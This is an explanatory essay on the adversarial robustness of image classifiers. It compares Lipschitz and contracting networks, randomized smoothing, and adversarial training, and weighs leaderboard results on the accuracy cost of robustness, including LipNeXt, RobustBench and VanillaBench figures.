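One proposal for making these networks robust borrows a test from stability theory, which calls the system stable if the eigenvalues of F's Jacobian have negative real parts. Small differences would then eventually die out. Meunier and colleagues object that the test rests on intuition and is hard to verify in practice. It can also miss temporary growth. For example, if dx/dt = Mx and M has rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1), both eigenvalues are −1, but a small difference can grow as much as 3.7-fold by time 1. The difference later shrinks toward zero, but that doesn't help a network that reads out its answer at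 time 1. Bounding the symmetric part of the Jacobian, as Meunier and colleagues do, rules out even temporary growth.

Contraction is a stronger property than the absence of growth, because it makes the distance between any two trajectories shrink exponentially. Too much contraction can be a problem in a neural ODE, because if every pair of starting points kept converging, the network would eventually give all images the same answer.

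Equilibrium networks, also called implicit networks, avoid that problem by feeding in the image differently. Jafarpour (2022), in *Robustness of Neural Networks via Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory*, describes them by the equations

x = φ(Ax + Bu + b), y = Cx + c,

where u is the image, x the hidden state and y the list of scores. Instead of passing through a stack of layers, x has to satisfy the first equation, which makes it a resting point of

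dx/dt = −x + φ(Ax + Bu + b).

If this system contracts, it has exactly one resting point for each image and reaches it from any starting state.

A contracting network can still be sensitive to the image, because the image stays in the equation throughout. Suppose the state is a single number, B is 1, and φ has a slope between 0 and 1. If u changes by δ, the resting point moves by at most δ plus |A| times its own movement, which works out to at most δ/(1 − |A|). Stronger contraction therefore gives a tighter bound. With A = 0.5 the state moves at most twice as far as the input, but with A = 0.9, where the system still contracts, it can move ten times as far. Jafarpour and his co-authors use norms other than L2 for this analysis, including L-infinity, which suits attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

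Without a guarantee, a network may appear stable only because of gradient masking. Meunier and colleagues mention two 2020 papers, one by Huang and co-authors and one by Li and co-authors, that treat residual networks as dynamical systems. Both groups argue that certain ways of solving the system's equation make gradient attacks harder to compute, but neither proves a bound. Huang and co-authors raise the possibility of masking in their title, *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized Neural ODEs Might Be from Obfuscated Gradients*.

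### Penalising large exponents during training

A softer approach leaves the network free to amplify differences but makes it costly. In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer add a penalty to the training loss of a neural ODE. For each training point they compute λ, the largest finite-time exponent from time 0 to a chosen time T₁. The penalty is

γ × the average of max(λ, δ),

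where γ sets its strength. Exponents below the threshold δ = 0.05 make no difference to it. With T₁ = 2, the network can stretch differences by e^0.1, or about 11%, before further stretching raises the loss.

They tested the penalty on two moons, a dataset of two interleaved crescents that Panahi and colleagues also used, with 4,000 training points. Both networks ran until T = 10 in steps of 0.1. One followed a single fixed rule, while the other switched between five simpler rules, each lasting two units of time.

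Penalising the exponent over the whole run achieved almost nothing. In the first network, it lowered the exponents nearly everywhere, but the classifications hardly changed because the final linear layer, which the penalty doesn't cover, made up for the smaller movements.

Penalising only the early part of the run had more effect. Kuehn and Wöhrer used T₁ = 2 with γ = 2 for the first network and T₁ = 6 with γ = 20 for the second. In both networks, the band where the predicted probability is within 0.1 of one half widened. The ridge of large exponents near the centre disappeared in the first network and blurred in the second. Kuehn and Wöhrer report that the first network kept its accuracy and became more robust.

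The evidence for robustness consists of plots of these bands and ridges. Kuehn and Wöhrer report no attacks and no robust accuracy. They suggest a wider band could make attacks easier to detect, and it does mean fewer confident mistakes near the boundary. But an attacker succeeds by crossing the boundary, and a wider band doesn't show that the boundary has moved away from the data. Panahi and colleagues' results also raise a doubt, since the penalty may suppress hidden sensitivity that never affected the answer.

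Kuehn and Wöhrer leave images to future work. Training with the penalty requires differentiating the Jacobian, and the computation grows with the square of T₁, so stopping at time 2 instead of 10 reduces it about 25-fold. They expect high-dimensional problems to need penalties on several of the largest exponents, because a network could reduce stretching in one direction and keep it in others. Even if that works, the penalty applies only at the training points and gives no guarantee for a new image.

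### A guarantee by vote

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee for almost any classifier, without touching its layers. The method makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the class with the most votes. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class and p_B the probability for the runner-up. By a theorem of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), no perturbation with an L2 length below

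R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the winner. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. Brau and colleagues explain the formula as a Lipschitz bound. Averaging over the noise smooths the probabilities of any classifier, however erratic, so that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The two values start 2.56 apart, and the gap shrinks by at most 2/σ = 4 per unit of distance, so they can't meet before a distance of 0.64.

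The vote takes a lot of computation. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly, so the method estimates it from a sample, and its guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. If all 100 noisy copies get the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 when σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all got the same label, the radius would be 1.9, so a thousand times as much computation makes the radius about two and a half times as large. A 1-Lipschitz network needs only a single pass.

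The largest radius that smoothing can certify with a given noise distribution also shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, according to results that Meunier and colleagues cite. The L2 formula above doesn't contain the dimension, but converting its radius to L-infinity brings the dimension in. An L2 radius of 0.64 covers an L-infinity change of only about 3/255 per value on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.4/255 on one with 224 × 224 pixels. The same conversion weakens the L2 certificates of Lipschitz networks.

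The noise is much longer than the perturbations it guards against. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 28, about 43 times the certified radius of 0.64. Smoothing in effect converts a classifier's tolerance of long random changes into a guarantee against short deliberate ones. For this to work, the classifier has to recognise very noisy images, which reduces its accuracy.

### The price in accuracy

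*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best certified figures available for 2025 and 2026. Training keeps the network's matrices orthogonal at every step, apart from small numerical errors that it corrects regularly. The network shifts some channels by one pixel instead of using convolution, and its activation function takes the absolute value of some numbers and leaves the rest unchanged. None of these operations increases the distance between two inputs. The table compares LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 with Meunier and colleagues' largest network and with BRONet, a 1-Lipschitz convolutional network from 2025. Some versions were also trained on artificial images from a diffusion model. The perturbation budgets are L2 distances of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255.

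| Network | Artificial images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex potential layers, 2021 | No | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| BRONet, 2025 | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, 2025 | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

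The last network, LipNeXt, has a clean accuracy less than three points below the 95.3% of Ilyas and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy fell to 4.5% under attack at a budget of 0.25. Artificial images helped LipNeXt, so the comparison favors it. Still, it is a learned classifier with good accuracy that doesn't amplify small differences anywhere, which refutes the claim that every learned model must do so. The part of the chaos claim that remains open is whether anyone can remove the amplification without losing accuracy.

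Adding layers need not make a network less robust to small changes. Hu and colleagues trained networks of different depths on 400 ImageNet classes and certified them against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1. Increasing the depth from 8 layers to 128 raised clean accuracy from 30.7% to 47.5% and certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.8%. If small differences inevitably compounded from layer to layer, the deeper networks should have done worse.

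On the full ImageNet, networks built this way have much lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. The largest LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a budget of 0.14. The ordinary ResNet18 in Shao and colleagues' tests had 70.0% clean accuracy with a tiny fraction of the parameters. When Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt for a budget of 1, its clean accuracy dropped to 41.0% and its certified accuracy was 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. At the smaller budget, LipNeXt's lead is slight, since BRONet reached 40.7% certified accuracy with artificial images and far fewer parameters.

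Some of the loss comes from a shortage of data. Without artificial images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.5 points but lowered its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 by 2.6 points, a sign of overfitting. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. At that rate, further gains soon require very large training sets.

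The cap itself accounts for another part of the lost accuracy. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) found that a network trained with a Lipschitz constant of 1 was much less accurate than one trained with a constant of 32. Rescaling a trained network's scores changes neither its answers nor its certified radii, so the difference must arise during training. A low cap forces the predicted probabilities to change gradually between classes, even where the right answer changes over a short distance. The network can't fit those places, and it stays underconfident elsewhere.

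Chiron and colleagues set the cap according to the network's confidence. After each pass through the training data, their method finds the number T that the scores must be divided by for the predicted probabilities to match the actual success rate, and then divides the cap by T. For example, an overconfident network with T = 1.25 and a cap of 32 would get a cap of 25.6. The cap settled at the same value from four different starting points. This gives a principled way to balance accuracy and robustness, but a lower cap still favours robustness over accuracy.

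## How much accuracy do the best robust classifiers give up today?

The most robust networks in standard tests have no guarantee of robustness. Their designers don't limit how much the layers can amplify differences between inputs, and rely on adversarial training instead. On unaltered images, the best of these networks are less accurate than the best ordinary classifiers by about 6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 12 on ImageNet. These gaps vary greatly with the ordinary classifier used for comparison. Under attack, the robust networks still misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images and nearly two fifths of ImageNet images.

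### One training step

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)].

Here f_θ is the network with parameters θ, x is an image with label y, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training images. The attacker picks the perturbation δ that maximizes the loss while staying within the budget. Training then adjusts θ to minimize this worst-case loss.

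Nobody can solve the attacker's part exactly for a deep network, so in practice PGD stands in for it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, train on CIFAR-10 with these steps:

1. Take a batch of images and add a random change of up to 8/255 to each.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and take ten PGD steps of 2/255 to raise the loss.
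3. Hold the attacked images fixed and adjust the parameters to lower the loss on them.
4. Throw the attacked images away and repeat with the next batch, because the old perturbations no longer fit the new parameters.

By their count, the attack makes each training step nine times as expensive.

A linear classifier with two inputs shows what the attack changes. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights of 1 and 4, and the input (1, 0.2) should get a positive score. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)), and the attacker can change each input by up to 0.3. The table shows one training step with a learning rate of 1.

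| Training | Input used | Score | Loss | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 0.2) | 1.8 | 0.15 | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Adversarial | (0.7, −0.1) | 0.3 | 0.55 | +0.30 | −0.04 |

Ordinary training raises both weights, because both inputs point to the right answer. The attacker can reverse the sign of the second input, so adversarial training lowers its weight. If that input really helps predict the class, the classifier becomes more robust but loses some accuracy.

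### Weighing clean loss against attacked loss

Many versions of adversarial training also include the loss on unaltered images. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, write the combined loss as

clean loss + β × (attacked loss − clean loss).

Setting β to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives Mądry and colleagues' version, which uses only the attacked images. With β = 1/2, the two losses in the example above average 0.35. TRADES instead penalises differences between the two predictions, so its β is on a different scale, and Bartoldson and colleagues set it to 5.

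In the *Generalist++* tests, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with β = 1 had 84.3% clean accuracy and 44.4% robust accuracy. With β = 1/2, the figures were 87.3% and 40.1%, so about 1.4 points of robust accuracy were lost for each point of clean accuracy gained. Changing β only trades one kind of accuracy for the other. The most obvious candidate for improving both is reducing overfitting.

### Why robust models overfit

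Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network withstood PGD on most of its training images but on fewer than half of the test images. Such training requires the network to give the right label throughout a small region around every training image, which is a lot more to fit than the image alone. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Alignment* that this requirement makes the decision boundary needlessly complicated. The boundary bends around the regions that training protected, and a new image may fall between them.

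They tested part of this idea on CIFAR-10. They called a training image a boundary image if a perturbation of only 0.8/255 could make a baseline network misclassify it. Weakening or omitting the attack on these images during training hardly changed robustness, and a suitably weakened attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other images sharply reduced robustness. So some of the lost accuracy seems to come from fitting full-sized regions around images where this brings no benefit.

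More data should help as well. Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust classification of two Gaussian clouds can take many more examples than ordinary classification. Wang and colleagues then showed that unlabelled examples, with labels supplied by the classifier, can close the gap. The number needed grows with the square root of the dimension. The theorem applies to Gaussian clouds, so it can't be used to work out how many photographs CIFAR-10 would need, but experience with extra images also suggests that more data helps.

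### What VanillaBench compares

RobustBench publishes each robust network's clean accuracy next to its robust accuracy. A clean accuracy of 84% doesn't reveal the cost of robustness, though, unless we also know what an ordinary network achieves on the same images. Bunzel supplies the missing figure in VanillaBench, which he compiled in July 2026. He took 186 robust models from RobustBench and subtracted several ordinary ("vanilla") accuracies from the clean accuracy of each:

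- the best and the median result on Papers with Code, a site that collects published scores;
- the best result available in the year the robust model appeared;
- the result of an ordinary network with the same architecture.

For 94 models, he found no published result for the same architecture and used a related one instead. The table's comparison by architecture excludes these substitutes. All gaps are in percentage points of clean accuracy.

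| Task | Robust models | Average gap to the best ordinary model | Average gap to the same architecture | Average gap to the best, ten most robust models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, Bunzel's average gap by architecture is 17.5 points with the substitutes included, but this figure looks wrong. He gives the most robust CIFAR-100 model a clean accuracy of 75.13% and says this is 20.21 points below its substitute, which implies that the substitute scores 95.34%. That is exactly the accuracy he gives for the same substitute on CIFAR-10, and far above the 80.75% he gives for a well-known network of the same family on CIFAR-100.

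The choice of comparison matters most for the best models. Bartoldson and colleagues' most robust CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 93.68%. That is only 1.1 points below the ordinary network listed on the leaderboard, which scores 94.78%. It is 1.7 points below the substitute that Bunzel uses for very large networks of this family, which scores 95.34%, and 5.8 points below the best ordinary classifier, which scores 99.5%.

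None of these three gaps measures only the accuracy lost to robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their network on hundreds of millions of generated images, while published results for ordinary networks of this kind are generally for networks trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images. The gaps of 1.1 and 1.7 points are therefore probably too small. The gap of 5.8 points may be too large because it also reflects differences in architecture and pretraining.

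Bunzel also compares robust models with ordinary ones that used no extra data, but this hardly changes his results. The best ordinary ImageNet score in this comparison is still 91.0%, from CoCa, even though CoCa was trained on a huge collection of captioned images. He acknowledges that the site's labels for extra data may be unreliable. A cleaner test would be to train each architecture twice on the same images, once with attacks and once without. He recommends something close to this for future work.

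### The best scores on the leaderboard

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, provides the leaderboard's models and scores as a software package. The table combines its list with Bunzel's figures. The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack except where noted below. The newest model Bunzel found on the leaderboard in July 2026 dates from 2024. The numbers after "WideResNet" give the depth and width, so WideResNet-94-16 has 94 layers and 16 times the basic number of channels.

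| Task | Robust model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.3% or 73.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
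| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | MeanSparse, Swin-L | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

MeanSparse, a method from 2024, takes an already robust network and suppresses small deviations of its features from their average. Bunzel reports a robust accuracy of 75.28% for the MeanSparse network on CIFAR-10, but Croce and colleagues list it at 73.10% on their leaderboard, RobustBench, below Bartoldson and colleagues' network. Neither source explains the difference, but RobustBench aims to publish the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, so the lower figure may come from a stronger attack. If so, the other MeanSparse results may also be a little high.

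MixedNUTS, another 2024 method, combines a robust network with an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy is 95.2% on unaltered images, 1.5 points higher than that of Bartoldson and colleagues' network, and 69.7% under attack, 4 points lower.

The list also includes a 2021 network designed for stability in the dynamical sense. It ends in a neural ODE that should settle at resting points where small disturbances die out. The network reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 64.2% robust accuracy. Another 2021 network with the same WideResNet-70-16 architecture but no neural ODE reached 92.2% and 66.6%. The two training recipes may differ, but stability of this kind hasn't produced a clear lead in robustness.

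### Data, size and longer training

RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* is an early copy of the leaderboard, from about the end of 2020. Comparing it with the later list shows how the CIFAR-10 record rose. Two of the entries come from 2020 work in which Gowal and co-authors trained the same architecture with and without extra photographs. In 2021, they replaced the extra photographs with images generated by a diffusion model. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) then used more realistic generated images.

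| Year | Model | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2020 | Gowal and co-authors, WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2020 | Gowal and co-authors, WideResNet-70-16 | Photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | Gowal and co-authors, WideResNet-70-16 | Generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
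| 2023 | *Better Diffusion Models*, WideResNet-70-16 | Generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | Generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The two 2020 rows come closest to a controlled test of extra data. The additional photographs raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 5.8. If the two traded off at a fixed rate, one should have fallen as the other rose. The extra photographs reduce overfitting, which had lowered both.

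Network size has a smaller effect, mostly on robustness. In the 2021 work with generated images, robust accuracy was 58.5% for a ResNet-18, 63.4% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.1% for a WideResNet-70-16, while clean accuracy rose only from 87.4% to 88.7%.

Longer training helps if researchers generate new images so that the network doesn't keep seeing the same ones. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million samples, with seven generated images for every real one. They also found that, for the same amount of computation, using a smaller network and more images than the 2023 record gave better results. Their WideResNet-82-8, with 79 million parameters, reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the earlier network, which had 267 million parameters.

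### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues chose these settings with the help of scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million images from generators of varying quality. One of their formulas is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. B and E also depend on how realistic the images are. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and E remains. The fit implies that network size and the number of images should grow at nearly the same rate. With 100 times as much computation, the best choice is a network about 9 times as large and about 11 times as many images.

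The loss E corresponds to a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with unlimited computation and perfectly realistic images. Getting near it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the study's best network needed. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and no generator in the study produced perfectly realistic images, so the exact height of the ceiling is less certain than its being below 100%.

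To find out where such a ceiling might come from, they looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to classify them. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, around 25% less often than on the same images before the attack. Assuming they would also recognise every image that the network got right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

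The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because too few of the four classifiers had recognised the original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, for example because the attack had made a horse look like another animal. Removing the invalid images from the test raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

A perturbation of 8/255 is not always hard for people to notice. An attack on an ordinary network usually leaves the picture recognisable, but an attack on a very robust network can change what the picture shows, and did so for about 7% of CIFAR-10 images. Even so, 1,902 of the robust network's 2,629 errors were on valid images, so flaws in the test don't explain most of its failures.

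The human result is only suggestive, because all three people belonged to the research team and the attack targeted the network rather than them. Attacks designed for people might fool them more often, which would make 90.5% too high. The figure's agreement with the predicted ceiling could also be partly luck.

Two years later, the top leaderboard score was still far below 90%. The best figure in Bunzel's data was MeanSparse's disputed 75.3%. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 focuses instead on improving the trade-off in networks small enough to train many times.

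### Recent attempts to narrow the gap

The *Generalist++* method trains two copies of a network together, one on unaltered images and the other on attacked ones. It keeps a running average of their parameters and, later in training, periodically resets both copies to that average. The result is a single network of the usual size.

*Robust Alignment* uses RAAT, which weakens the attack on boundary images and adds a second term to the loss. RAAT makes two randomly altered copies of an image, attacks both and blends the results. The added term trains the network to make its prediction for the blend match the same blend of its predictions for the two copies before the attack. This lets the network's internal values change gradually as the perturbation grows, as long as the label stays the same.

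The table compares each method with a baseline from the same paper that uses the same architecture. The baseline is ordinary PGD adversarial training in every row but the last, which compares ReBAT, a stronger method from 2023, with and without RAAT. All robust accuracies come from AutoAttack at the standard L-infinity budgets.

| Method | Data and network | Baseline, clean | Baseline, robust | New method, clean | New method, robust |
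|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.3% | 44.4% | 89.1% | 46.1% |
| Generalist | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 87.3% | 46.1% | 91.0% | 52.9% |
| Generalist | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.0% | 35.0% | 65.5% | 35.9% |
| RAAT | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9% | 46.7% | 83.7% | 47.9% |
| RAAT | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% | 51.0% | 87.5% | 51.8% |
| RAAT with ReBAT | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 82.1% | 50.7% | 82.8% | 51.7% |

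Both methods improve robustness without lowering clean accuracy. Generalist's gains on CIFAR-10 are measured from a weaker baseline, which may be partly why they look much larger. Its improved ResNet-18 reached a robust accuracy of 46.1%, below the 46.7% of the plain ResNet-18 in *Robust Alignment*. The baseline doesn't as easily explain Generalist's gain of almost 5 points in clean accuracy, but on ImageNet that gain is only 1.5 points.

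Some of Generalist's robustness may also come from averaging parameters during training, which other researchers do without a second copy. *Robust Alignment*, by Wang and colleagues, reports 83.5% clean and 49.9% robust accuracy for PGD training with such averaging on a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18.

RAAT's gains are small but appear on several networks. In its ResNet-18 comparison, the best older method had 83.4% clean and 47.7% robust accuracy. RAAT raised these by only 0.3 and 0.2 points, less than the variation between training runs. At this rate, better training methods alone won't soon close a gap of 6 points, whereas extra data has already produced gains of that size.

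### What the scores leave out

A robust accuracy figure applies to one norm and one attack budget. In the *Generalist++* tests, the ResNet-18 trained against L-infinity attacks kept 57.0% accuracy under L2 attacks of about 0.5. A version of Generalist trained against both norms kept 65.1% under the L2 attacks and 46.2% under L-infinity attacks. Wang and colleagues report a "union" accuracy of 55.7%, but this is the average of those two figures. The share of images that withstand both attacks can't be higher than 46.2%.

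Larger budgets quickly erode the scores. Doubling the budget cut the robust accuracy of Singh and colleagues' large ConvNeXt by nearly half.

Changes that hardly bother people can also alter pixel values greatly. Rotating a photograph slightly or shifting it sideways moves edges onto new pixels, some of which may change by most of their range. Fog is another example. Croce and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and three adversarially trained ones on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the robust ones classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which improves accuracy on average across the types of image damage in the same collection.

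RobustBench generally accepts only networks that give the same output every time, have usable gradients and don't run an optimisation on each image. These rules make AutoAttack more reliable, but they exclude Hill and colleagues' chaotic defence, which adds fresh noise at every step. They also exclude a diffusion classifier that adjusts each image before classifying it. Its reported robust accuracy of 75.67% is higher than Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.7%, but the two classifiers weren't tested the same way.

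RobustBench invites researchers to submit stronger attacks, which could still lower the scores of the models it accepts. But so far, the scores for conventional adversarial training have held up well. The 2020 leaderboard and the later list both show TRADES at 53.08% and the best 2020 network at 65.87%.

Finally, the scores cover only small changes to real photographs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random static and followed the gradient until a network assigned more than 90% confidence to a chosen class, such as "cat". For an ordinary network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to produce images that varied in fewer directions, but even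 the most robust network's images varied in far more directions than real photographs.

They conclude that robustness requires reducing this number to the human level. The measurement partly reflects the method, because random static already varies in every direction and the search stops as soon as the network is confident. But it shows that networks can confidently classify images that look like noise to a person as cats, and a test that starts from photographs won't find those errors.
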